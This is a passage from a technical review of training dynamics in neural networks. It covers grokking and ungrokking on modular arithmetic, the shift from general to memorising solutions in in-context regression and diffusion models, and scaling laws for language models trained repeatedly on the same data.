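The memorising and generalising solutions score equally when $0.5n = 100$, so the *critical dataset size* is $n = 200$. Below it, the memorising solution scores best, and no amount of further training will change that. On a small enough table, the critical size could exceed the number of entries, and memorising would then score better even with the whole table in the training set.

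Stronger weight decay doesn't change the threshold. If it multiplies both penalties by $\lambda$, the condition becomes $0.5\lambda n = 100\lambda$, and $\lambda$ cancels. Stronger weight decay can still affect how long training takes to reach the end point. Without weight decay, both penalties are zero, and the theory gives no reason to expect either solution.

Varma and colleagues tested the assumption about how large the parameters need to be for each method. They trained networks on random labels to get pure memorising, and on large training sets to get the pure rule, checking that over 95% of the size of the output scores came from the trigonometric method. To produce scores of a given size, the memorising networks needed larger parameters as the dataset grew, while the parameter size needed for the rule stayed the same. The parameter size needed varied considerably with the random starting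 parameters, and some memorising networks needed smaller parameters than networks using the rule.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported. If a network has already learned the rule and is then trained further on a dataset below the critical size, it should lose the rule, because memorising a dataset that small is more efficient.

Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they answered every one correctly, then continued training them on only a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this *ungrokking*. The networks lost the general rule below a sharp threshold in subset size, and changing the strength of weight decay hardly moved that threshold, as their theory predicts.

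The network in these runs had already learned the rule, and the rule still fit every training example, so slow learning can't explain why the network switched to memorising. With weight decay and too few examples, training ends in memorisation even when it starts from a network that generalises perfectly.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, and a network might settle on a mixture of the two. Varma and colleagues looked for this *semi-grokking* in 200 runs, with ten sets of starting parameters at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six runs clearly ended that way. In one of them, test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted its training data, then levelled off at 83%.

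Many other runs looked like semi-grokking only for a while. One run on 1,532 pairs reached about 55% test accuracy at epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million epochs, then rose to 100%. Its test loss began to rise at epoch 32 million, and Varma and colleagues don't know why. They suspect that each plateau lasts until the model learns a more efficient version of the rule, and that many of the runs that generalised partially would have generalised fully with more training. The true end point may therefore be a mixture in fewer than six in 200 runs.

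The critical size is also less definite than the table of invented numbers suggests. Networks that started from random parameters reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that started with the rule ended at the same accuracy with only 800–1,000. Varma and colleagues concede that the idea of a single critical size is "oversimplified". On small datasets, the networks that started with the rule also ended with lower training loss than those that started from random parameters. Long training from random parameters had therefore stopped short of the best solution available, so a run may not reach the solution that scores best under the penalty.

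### Grokking without weight decay

The theory relies on weight decay, so it doesn't explain why the million-step division run generalised without any. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, never generalised without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues accept that their theory is incomplete, and suspect that the implicit bias of gradient descent also favours the rule, but more slowly.

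Prieto and colleagues instead attribute the failures to rounding error, which they argue stops learning in a network without weight decay before the network can find the rule. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 40% of the table for addition modulo 113, and its test accuracy stayed at chance. When they replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly and causes less rounding error, the same network generalised, still without weight decay. Its weights grew substantially as it generalised, so grokking doesn't require shrinking weights.

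They also tried to remove the delay between memorising and generalising by dropping the part of the gradient that points along the current weights, which mainly scales up the output scores. With this change, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no memorising phase.

These experiments provide more evidence about the delay before generalisation than about what the network converges to. Ungrokking, in which a network loses a working rule when its dataset shrinks, is the best evidence for circuit efficiency, and the rounding account does not predict it. The two accounts are compatible, because weight decay could both stop the output scores from growing and favour the more efficient circuit.

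Other changes to the set-up lengthen or shorten the delay:

- With less weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' networks took much longer to generalise. Xu and colleagues' 2026 proof for linear models gives a delay inversely proportional to weight decay.
- Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual input, which has a separate position for every number, with random binary codes 14 digits long. Memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together.
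- Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, did the opposite. They induced grokking by adding input dimensions that carried spurious information. Gning and Dohmatob's 2026 linear model, with its columns of pure noise, works in a similar way.

The last two results suggest that the delay depends on how easy memorising is compared with learning the rule. If so, the task alone doesn't determine whether grokking occurs, because the same sums can produce a long delay or none.

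### Training on for ten million steps

A model can lose the rule after grokking if training continues. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) extended two standard experiments far beyond their usual length. In both, test accuracy fell again while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this late collapse *anti-grokking*.

The first experiment trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. The starting weights were eight times their usual size, the loss was squared error, and there was no weight decay. Test accuracy began to climb steeply after about 100,000 steps and peaked at around a million. By ten million steps, or two million passes through the images, it had dropped to about 50%. When the starting weights were scaled by four instead of eight, accuracy also fell, from an average of 89% to 62%.

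In the second experiment, a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy averaged 97% in the grokking phase and 68% after the collapse.

Prakash and Martin's networks kept much of what they had learned, although the abstract describes test accuracy as falling "back to chance". They scored 50% and 68%, while guessing gives 10% on ten digits and less than 1% on 113 possible sums. The addition network still showed remnants of the rule. Averaged over all pairs, its output scores favoured the correct answer, and the same frequencies still dominated those scores. But in the layer that encodes the input numbers, the strongest component's share had fallen from 22% to 2%. This looks more like a rule obscured by noise than a return to stored answers.

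On MNIST, test accuracy collapsed without weight decay, but with weight decay set to 0.01 it fell only slightly from its peak and then held steady. Prakash and Martin (2025) noted in an earlier, MNIST-only version of *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* that the collapse doesn't contradict the circuit-efficiency theory, because the theory assumes weight decay. For the addition run, they list the transformer's architecture settings but not its weight decay, so it's unclear whether the theory should have applied.

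Their own diagnosis concerns a few very large weights. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which removes any pattern but keeps the values, and compared the result with what random-matrix theory predicts. The shuffled MNIST matrices matched the prediction up to the peak in test accuracy. After the collapse they had outliers, averaging 7.5 in the first layer. But the run with weight decay also had two outliers in that layer and lost very little accuracy. The outliers may be a useful warning sign, but they don't explain what made the weights grow.

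The rounding error that Prieto and colleagues describe is unlikely to be the cause on MNIST. It arises in the loss that most classifiers use, but this network used squared error. It also used 64-bit arithmetic, which makes rounding errors smaller.

The optimiser is a better suspect. Adam scales each update by the recent size of the gradient:

$$\text{update} = \frac{\gamma\, m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

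Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, normally $10^{-8}$. Suppose the gradient stays at one millionth. Then $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are both one millionth, and with a learning rate of 0.001 the update is about 0.001, the same as for a steady gradient of 1. So a network that fits its data almost perfectly can keep receiving full-sized updates. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ makes the update in this example about a hundred times smaller.

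In an experiment close to the MNIST one, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026, *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*) trained a four-layer network on 1,000 digits with squared error for ten million steps. With Adam's default settings, the loss became very unstable, accuracy deteriorated, and more and more neurons went dead, outputting zero for every training picture. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ kept the loss stable, as did AMSGrad, a version of Adam that prevents updates from growing in this way by keeping track of the largest past value of $v$. Plain gradient descent on mini-batches ran for 20 million steps without trouble.

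Prakash and Martin used AdamW, which is the same as Adam when weight decay is zero, with the default $\epsilon$. It is plausible that their MNIST network collapsed for the same reason, but this is only an inference, because neither paper tests whether the collapse still happens with a stable optimiser. The two cases also don't fully match, because the instability in van den Beemt and colleagues' run damaged training accuracy too, whereas Prakash and Martin's network kept perfect training accuracy.

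If Adam caused the collapse, a network trained with a different optimiser on the same 1,000 pictures might keep its peak accuracy indefinitely. Otherwise, the original network's success at a million steps was a temporary stage in training.

### How common is grokking?

Tables of sums are small, regular and free of errors. Even with such data, Power and colleagues found long delays between memorising and generalising mainly when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. Nanda and colleagues found that training and test losses fell together when there was enough data.

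In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic. They explain grokking by the overall size of the weights. As the weights get larger, training loss typically falls and then stays low (an L shape), while test loss falls and then rises again (a U shape). A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data immediately but still have a high test loss until its weights slowly shrink towards the bottom of the U. The MNIST network with its starting weights multiplied by eight is an example, though few people would train an image classifier that way for practical use.

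Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, by contrast, argued in 2024 that deep networks always grok. They trained ordinary image networks far past the point of fitting their data and saw a sudden late gain in robustness to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture designed to make a network misclassify it. Van den Beemt and colleagues reproduced the gain, then tried stronger attacks. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps had almost no robustness to them. The original attack uses the network's gradients to find a damaging change, and very long training had made those gradients uninformative. The small MNIST networks kept some robustness, which may be real, but the late gain is now little evidence that standard image networks grok.

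There is even less evidence from large language models. Prakash and Martin examined OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and found that an unusual number of layers had the statistics they associate with overfitting. They measured only the finished weights and had no record of test performance during training, so the result can't show that either model grokked or collapsed.

A large model may also learn to generalise without a visible jump in test accuracy. Varma and colleagues point out that the jump in arithmetic depends on having two kinds of circuit, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient, with nothing in between. Predicting text takes many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and they expect these to differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Rules could then replace memorised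 answers in one small area after another while the overall test score improved smoothly. Grokking, in the sense of a sudden jump in test accuracy, appears to be uncommon outside prepared settings, but test curves alone can't show how often rules gradually replace memorised answers.

Modular arithmetic is also unusual in that its training tables contain no wrong answers. This affects the end point, because a single rule can fit all the data perfectly. With mislabelled photographs or noisy measurements, the rule can't fit every training example, and the order can reverse, with the network generalising first and memorising later.

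## Regression tasks and images: generalising first, memorising later

Language models can learn a task from examples in their input without any change to their parameters, an ability called *in-context learning*. Researchers study it in small transformers trained on simple regression problems. Some of these networks first learn to infer any rule from the examples, but with further training they lose that ability and handle only the rules that appeared in training. Image generators similarly produce new images at first and copies of their training images later.

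### Two ways to infer a rule

In one dimension, a rule is a number $t$, and the output for an input $x$ is $y = tx$ plus some noise. The network receives a few pairs $(x, y)$ that follow the same rule, then another $x$, and has to predict its $y$. Before training, the researchers draw a list of $M$ rules at random. The list stays fixed, but each training sequence uses one of its rules with new inputs and new noise, so no sequence repeats.

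Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, compare trained networks with two ideal predictors. The *list-based predictor* considers only the $M$ listed rules. Its estimate is their weighted average:

$$\hat{t}_{\text{list}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m t_m}{\sum_m w_m}, \qquad w_m = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m x_j)^2\Big)$$

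Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and a rule that fits the examples badly gets a weight close to zero. The *ridge predictor* assumes that the rule could be any number from the normal distribution that produced the list, with mean 0 and variance 1. In one dimension, its estimate is

$$\hat{t}_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Suppose the list contains only the rules +1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.125. The input contains one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, from a new rule, 0.5. The rule +1 misses the example by 0.5, so its weight is $e^{-1}$, or 0.368. The rule −1 misses it by 1.5, so its weight is $e^{-9}$, about 0.0001. The list-based estimate is therefore about 0.999, while the ridge estimate is 0.5/1.125, about 0.444. If the next input is also 1, the right answer before noise is 0.5, so the ridge prediction is close and the list-based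 prediction is about twice what it should be.

The list-based predictor does much better on the listed rules. The table gives the average squared error of each predictor's answer after one example at $x = 1$, excluding the unpredictable noise in the new label.

| True rule | List-based predictor | Ridge predictor |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 (listed) | 0.007 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 (new) | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The list-based predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, however long the list. The best guess under squared error is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. In training, only the $M$ listed rules are possible, and the list-based predictor computes exactly this average. Any other predictor $f$ has a higher loss:

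$$L(f) = L(\text{list}) + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \text{list})^2\big]$$

The extra term is zero only if $f$ gives the same answers as the list-based estimate. Ridge can't match it for any finite $M$, because a weighted average of listed rules stays within their range, while the ridge estimate keeps growing with $y$. For $y = 3$ in the example, the list-based estimate is 1 and the ridge estimate is 2.67. The difference in loss shrinks as the list gets longer and covers the likely rules more densely, but it never reaches zero. The memorising solution therefore has strictly lower loss here, whereas a stored list of sums and the rule of addition fit error-free data equally well.

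### The general solution appears, then fades

Carroll and colleagues used rules with eight numbers each and sequences of 16 pairs. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, using 1,024 new sequences per step and no weight decay. The list of rules varied in length between networks, from 1 to 32,768 entries, and one further network got a new rule for every sequence. They tested every network on new rules throughout training.

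With very short lists, the networks moved straight towards the list-based predictor. With lists of 16 to 128 rules, their loss on new rules fell towards ridge's, then rose to the list-based predictor's. With 362 rules or more, the networks came close to ridge and were still close to it when training ended.

| Rules in the list | Step with the lowest loss on new rules | Behaviour at step 150,000 |
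|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | list-based |
| 64 | 9,200 | list-based |
| 128 | 14,700 | list-based |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 512 | 34,400 | close to ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | close to ridge |

With 128 rules, the network was most general about a tenth of the way through training. The two predictors differ most on the first few pairs of a sequence, when there is too little evidence to determine eight numbers. The later improvement in training loss comes mainly from those early predictions, where using the list helps most.

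It is unclear whether the networks with long lists would have memorised them eventually. The list-based predictor has the lower loss at every list length, so Carroll and colleagues' own theory predicts that they would. The researchers consider whether the networks had too few parameters, trained for too little time, or lost flexibility late in training, but reach no firm conclusion. Smaller networks stopped memorising at slightly shorter lists, which suggests that capacity plays some part. Loss on new rules near the threshold was lowest around step 30,000, which left plenty of time for a change and is evidence against too little training.

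### Why ridge comes before the list

If the list-based predictor always has the lower loss, we need to explain why training leads to ridge at all. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that ridge, the general solution, is roughly a simplified version of the memorising list-based predictor, and that training reaches ridge on the way to memorising.

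The one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. After one example at $x = 1$, the list-based estimate is $\tanh(8y)$, an S-shaped curve in $y$, and the ridge estimate is the straight line $0.889y$. This line has the lowest training loss of any straight line, because the rules +1 and −1 have the same mean and variance as the distribution that ridge assumes. A learner that fits a straight line before it fits the curve's bends will therefore pass through the ridge estimate, even though its training data contain only two rules.

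Turnbull and Simon analyse this in kernel regression, a method that combines fixed features of the input. As the number of training sequences grows, the model first learns the average of the listed rules, then something close to ridge regression, then the details that distinguish individual rules. On this view, a network that generalises to new rules is underfitting its training data.

Their theory also predicts that memorisation depends on more than the length of the list. Ridge depends on the mean and variance of the rules, so to memorise, the network must learn how the list differs from a normal distribution in other ways. They tested this on 12-layer transformers, each trained on 256 rules whose mean and variance matched the normal distribution. In some lists, they also reduced the fourth cumulant, a statistic related to how heavy a distribution's tails are. Networks trained on ordinary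 random lists began to memorise earliest. Cutting the fourth cumulant to 30% of its usual size delayed memorisation, and with it at zero the network kept generalising throughout the run.

In a more extreme test, they chose just four three-dimensional rules whose mean and variance exactly matched those of the normal distribution. A network with fixed random features generalised almost perfectly from these four rules and hadn't memorised them after a billion samples, though in theory it eventually would. Longer random lists may therefore help partly because they more closely resemble the normal distribution they were drawn from. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ordinary random lists. In its calculations, test loss rises late in training with 10 rules but falls steadily with 100.

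### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn the same intuition into a formula for when the change happens. They treat a network's answers as a mixture of those of the memorising and generalising predictors. The mixture depends on a score, which in simplified notation is

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) - C(M)$$

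Here $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L(M)$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is, and $C(M)$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the formula to trained networks. When $\eta$ is negative, the network behaves mostly like the general predictor, and when it is positive, mostly like the memorising one. Early in training the complexity penalty dominates. The first term grows with $N$, so the memorising predictor overtakes at

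$$N^* = \left(\frac{C(M)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

A longer list raises this number both because it takes more information to store and because it gives a smaller advantage in loss. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and doubling the list doubles $C$ and halves $\Delta L$, the time to memorisation grows sixteenfold. If the advantage in loss becomes small enough, the time can approach infinity.

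Complexity in this sense can't be computed exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing the code and data for each predictor and taking the smallest file. They then fitted three constants to networks from 11 training runs in each of three settings: regression, classification, and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn after seeing earlier draws. Across many variations in network width and task size, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions, and it did about as well on the urn task.

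The time to memorisation grew faster than the number of urns, and the last two observed crossovers came later than predicted. Gradually lowering the learning rate had helped the networks keep to the predicted path, but this effect seemed to wear off later in training, which slowed the move towards memorisation. Even with many urns, the networks kept drifting slowly towards the memorising predictor. This is some evidence that a network which seems to have settled on the general solution may just need more training to memorise.

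A good fit with three adjustable constants doesn't explain why networks learn simpler solutions first. The fitted complexity penalty also shrinks as networks get wider, so it isn't a property of the task alone. Carroll and colleagues measured complexity by estimating how many parameters a trained network effectively uses. This estimate rose with the number of rules in the list, as they expected, but levelled off above 32, perhaps because the networks only approximated the list-based predictor.

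*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the order of events for the urn task without fitting any constants. It describes the task as a model of text in which each document draws its words from one of $D$ topics, where a topic is a set of probabilities for $K$ possible words. The best way to predict the next word for an unfamiliar topic is to count how often each word has appeared so far, add one to every count, and scale the results to sum to one. The amount of data needed to learn this method doesn't depend on the number of topics.

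A specialised predictor has to know all the topics, which takes $D(K-1)$ numbers. With $N$ training documents of $T$ words each, the best possible learner's remaining loss above that of a perfect specialist is about

$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}$$

For 512 topics, 32 possible words and documents of 128 words, this is about 0.06 with 1,000 documents and 0.006 with 10,000. One-layer transformers followed the predicted curve. They learned to count first, then specialised once there were far more training words than numbers to learn.

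Specialising becomes worthwhile once this remaining loss is smaller than the specialist's advantage over counting. More topics raise the remaining loss and shrink the advantage, so the amount of data needed should grow faster than the number of topics. This agrees with the faster-than-proportional growth Wurgaft and colleagues observed. However, Cagnetta and Christensen vary the number of documents, not the number of passes through a fixed set. In their model, a sufficiently flexible and well-trained network must end up specialised if it gets unlimited documents from the same fixed topics.

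### Competition inside the network

A general method can fade even when it gets every training answer right. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a 12-layer transformer on images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes, with 20 images per class. Every input contained eight labelled images and a ninth to classify. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. It could also memorise each class's label, since the labels never changed.

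One test checked which method the network used. Its inputs contained two classes with new labels, 0 and 1, assigned at random, so only copying would work. Accuracy on this test rose and then fell, while training loss continued to decline. An earlier study of the same set-up had stopped at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, whereas most of these runs lasted up to 50 million. Deeper networks also lost the ability to copy. Accuracy fell more slowly with more classes or wider networks.

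Both methods can reach perfect accuracy on this task, so it isn't obvious why the model ends up relying on memorised labels. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying leaves a slightly higher loss, because a transformer never matches images with complete certainty. They also found signs that the two methods compete for the network's capacity. Wider networks kept the ability to copy for longer, but they were no better at copying when it was the only method that worked.

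A moderate penalty on large parameters stopped the decline in copying for as long as training ran. This fits the circuit-efficiency theory of grokking, if copying needs smaller parameters than storing the labels. Penalising only the attention layers, which move information between parts of the input, did not help. Penalising the layers most likely to store the labels slowed the decline. But the penalties that preserved copying left little or no memorisation of the labels.

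*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes two separate circuits in a two-layer transformer trained on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the current state sets the probabilities of the next. The general circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came after them. The memorising circuit identifies which chain produced the sequence and retrieves that chain's stored probabilities. When the researchers inserted the internal signal for chain B while the network processed a sequence from chain A, the network predicted with B's probabilities.

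The outcome depended on two thresholds in the number of chains. Below about 94 chains, the network memorised them without ever forming the full general circuit. Close to that number, the result varied with the network's starting parameters. Slowing the general circuit's learning roughly doubled this threshold, and helping the memorising circuit by supplying the chain's identity raised it about tenfold. These interventions are good evidence that the two circuits compete and that whichever becomes useful first takes over.

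Above 94 chains, the general circuit formed first and the memorising circuit replaced it later. The time before this replacement grew roughly as $(K_2 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains and $K_2$ is about 7,000. Going from 3,500 chains to 6,300 would make it about 25 times as long. Above $K_2$, Gibson and colleagues expect the network to generalise indefinitely, because it can no longer store and retrieve the chains well enough to beat the general method. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities cut the corresponding threshold by a factor of ten. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because no finite run can show that the memorising circuit will never take over.

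These results suggest an answer to the question Carroll and colleagues left open: whether a network given a long list is unable to store it or is slowly approaching memorisation. The two cases look much the same at the end of a run.

### Why a perfect denoiser copies its training images

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are the second case. In training, such a model receives images with random noise added and learns to estimate the noise or, equivalently, the clean image.

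With a finite training set, the estimate with the lowest training loss is easy to write down. Let $x^\nu$ be the training images, and let $x$ be one of them, shrunk by a factor $a$ and with noise of variance $\Delta$ added. The best estimate of the clean image is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_\nu w_\nu x^\nu}{\sum_\nu w_\nu}, \qquad w_\nu = \exp\Big(-\frac{\|x - a x^\nu\|^2}{2\Delta}\Big)$$

This is the list-based predictor with training images in place of rules. As the noise decreases, almost all the weight goes to the nearest training image. For example, two training images might have one pixel each, with brightness 0.2 and 0.8. If we ignore the shrinking of the images, the best estimate for a noisy brightness of 0.45 is 0.50 when the noise variance is 1, 0.23 when it is 0.01, and 0.20 when it is 0.001. By the end of the denoising process, the model has reproduced a training image.

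A model that minimised the training loss exactly would therefore copy its training images, unless there were astronomically many of them. Fresh noise at every step doesn't prevent this, just as fresh inputs don't stop a transformer from learning a fixed list of rules.

### Memorisation takes longer with more images

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long this takes. They trained a 4-million-parameter U-Net, a standard image network, on sets of 128 to 32,768 faces from CelebA, reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels. At intervals they generated 10,000 pictures and counted a picture as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

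Picture quality reached its best level after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Memorisation began after about 300 steps per training image. At that rate it would start at roughly 300,000 steps with 1,000 images and at 3 million with 10,000, so the period in which the model makes good new faces gets longer as the training set grows. With around 330 images, memorisation would begin just as picture quality reached its best level. With 32,768 images, test loss was still close to training loss after 11 million steps.

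The time to memorisation still grew in proportion to the number of training images when Bonnaire and colleagues used every image in every step. After a given number of steps, each image had then appeared equally often regardless of the size of the set, so the delay with larger sets was not caused by the model seeing each image less often.

Across networks with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, doubling the width roughly halved both the time to make good pictures and the time to memorise. The ratio between the two times therefore hardly changed over this range.

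Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, explain the two times with a matrix that records how much training on one noisy picture changes the output for another. The matrix has strong and weak patterns, and training learns the strong ones first. A pattern of strength $\lambda$ takes a time of about

$$\tau \approx \frac{nm}{d\lambda}$$

for $n$ images with $d$ pixels and $m$ noisy copies of each. One group of patterns describes features common to the whole collection. Their strength is proportional to $nm/d$, so the time to learn them doesn't depend on $n$. The other group describes the noise on individual images, and its strength is proportional only to $m$. Learning it takes a time proportional to $n/d$, which grows linearly with the number of images.

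The calculation assumes a very wide network whose parameters barely change, but Urfin and colleagues found the same two groups in ordinary U-Nets. When they added a penalty aimed at the second group, the U-Nets memorised much less, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than the matching growth rates alone.

More data can also prevent memorisation however long a network trains. Above a certain number of images, which depends on the model, the network lacks the capacity to represent the exact minimiser of the training loss and settles on a smoother function. In the simplified model that Bonnaire and colleagues solved, this happens once there are more images than parameters, although a small gap between training and test loss remains. They did not find the threshold for the U-Nets, because that would require unlimited training. They measured how many images were needed to avoid memorisation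 after one, three and eight times the number of steps needed for good pictures, and the number was still rising.

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) also finds that the training time before memorisation begins grows linearly with dataset size, and concludes that training stops too early for most large models to memorise. But some images are memorised, since researchers have recovered training images from Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, two widely used generators. An average time to memorisation also hides differences between examples. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), models trained on artificial data copied the most typical examples first, though every example appeared only once in the training set. The models reproduced fragments of examples before any whole ones.

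### What decides the direction

Whether a network moves from memorising to generalising or the other way round depends on which solution it learns faster and which has the lower training loss, including any penalty. In modular arithmetic, the network memorises faster, but with weight decay and enough examples, the general rule has the lower loss. In the regression and image tasks, the network learns the general solution faster, but the memorising solution has the lower loss. In both cases, extra training pushes the network towards the solution with the lower loss.

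Weight decay could change the outcome in regression too. Suppose the list-based predictor lowers the loss by $\Delta L$ but needs larger parameters, which add $\lambda\,\Delta S$ to the penalty. The general solution, ridge regression, then has the lower total of loss and penalty whenever $\lambda\,\Delta S$ is greater than $\Delta L$. Longer lists should increase $\Delta S$ and reduce $\Delta L$, so beyond some length ridge would be the best solution and not just an early one. Stronger weight decay would reduce that length. The critical dataset size in modular arithmetic doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, because there the two solutions fit the data equally well.

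Singh and colleagues' classification runs point this way, but Carroll and colleagues' regression networks had no weight decay, so weight decay can't explain why the networks trained on long lists stayed close to ridge. Without a penalty, a network with enough capacity and training time can still lower its training loss by learning the list.

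## Language models trained many times on the same text

Two experiments with repeated text seem to contradict each other. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (*Pre-training under infinite compute*, 2025) trained language models from scratch on a small collection of web text and found that too many passes over it made them worse. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026) started with models already trained on huge amounts of text and trained them further on worked solutions. They found that 32 passes over a small set gave more than twice the accuracy of one pass over a set 32 times as large.

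### Too many passes over 200 million tokens

*Pretraining* is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Researchers usually judge it by *validation loss*, the average loss on text held out of training:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the held-out text, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to it. A loss of 3.75 corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.4% for the right token ($e^{-3.75}$), and a loss of 3.43 to about 3.2%. Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because the next token of a text is rarely certain.

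Kim and colleagues fixed the training data at 200 million tokens and put no limit on compute. They began with the usual weight decay of 0.1. As a model with 300 million parameters made more passes over the data, its training loss kept falling, but its validation loss fell and then rose. Even with the number of epochs tuned separately for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best validation loss with this recipe was about 3.75.

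This is the order of events in the regression and image tasks, where networks learned something general first and memorised later.

### Infinite compute without endless training

Much stronger weight decay changed the results. Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs, and found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount.

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
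|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, validation loss fell steadily with model size. They fitted a curve to the four results:

$$\hat{L}(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The first term shrinks towards zero as the model grows, so the curve approaches 3.43 without reaching it. This value is the curve's *asymptote*, and it serves as an estimate of the best loss that this recipe could reach with a model of unlimited size. The formula gives about 3.60 for 300 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion, so the largest model they trained is already close to the estimated limit. Still, four results are few for fitting three constants, and Kim and colleagues themselves call their asymptotes rough estimates.

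Kim and colleagues reached a lower loss by training several models of the same size, with different starting parameters and data orders, and averaging their output scores. For models with 300 million parameters, they estimated that the loss of this *ensemble* would approach 3.34 as the number of models grew. The estimate fell to 3.27 when each model trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay. Those settings make a single model worse, because it overfits more, but they improve the ensemble. Kim and colleagues suggest that overfitted models learn different useful features of the data. They estimated a limit of 3.17 when both the size and the number of models grow, by fitting curves to the asymptotes of other curves.

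Kim and colleagues measured some of the ensemble's advantage directly, without extrapolation. An ensemble of eight models had a loss of 3.32. They then trained a single new model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of the original data and text generated by the ensemble. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original data alone. A model of this size can therefore represent a much better solution than the one it reaches when trained only on the original 200 million tokens.

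All these are limits in the size and number of models, not in the number of training steps on a fixed dataset. Strong weight decay made larger models useful, but the best single models still trained for only 8 or 16 epochs, and doubling that number with the other settings unchanged didn't improve them.

### Scaling laws for repeated text

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts loss from quantities such as model size and the amount of data. The best-known law for repeated text, published by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, treats each further pass as worth less than the one before. If a dataset has $U$ tokens and the model makes $r$ passes after the first, the law counts them as equivalent to

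$$\hat{D} = U\left(1 + r^*\big(1 - e^{-r/r^*}\big)\right)$$

tokens of fresh text, where $r^*$ is a fitted constant. With $r^* = 15$, for example, endless repetition would be worth at most 16 times the original text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the 2023 findings: about four epochs cost almost nothing compared with fresh data, useful gains continued to roughly 16, and they ended at about 40.

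This law describes a model that improves ever more slowly and then levels off. It can't describe one that gets worse, and according to Kim and colleagues, when the 2023 researchers fitted the law, they left out most of the runs that overfitted.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting. Their simplest version, with $R$ for the total number of epochs, is

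$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(UR)^{\beta}} + P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

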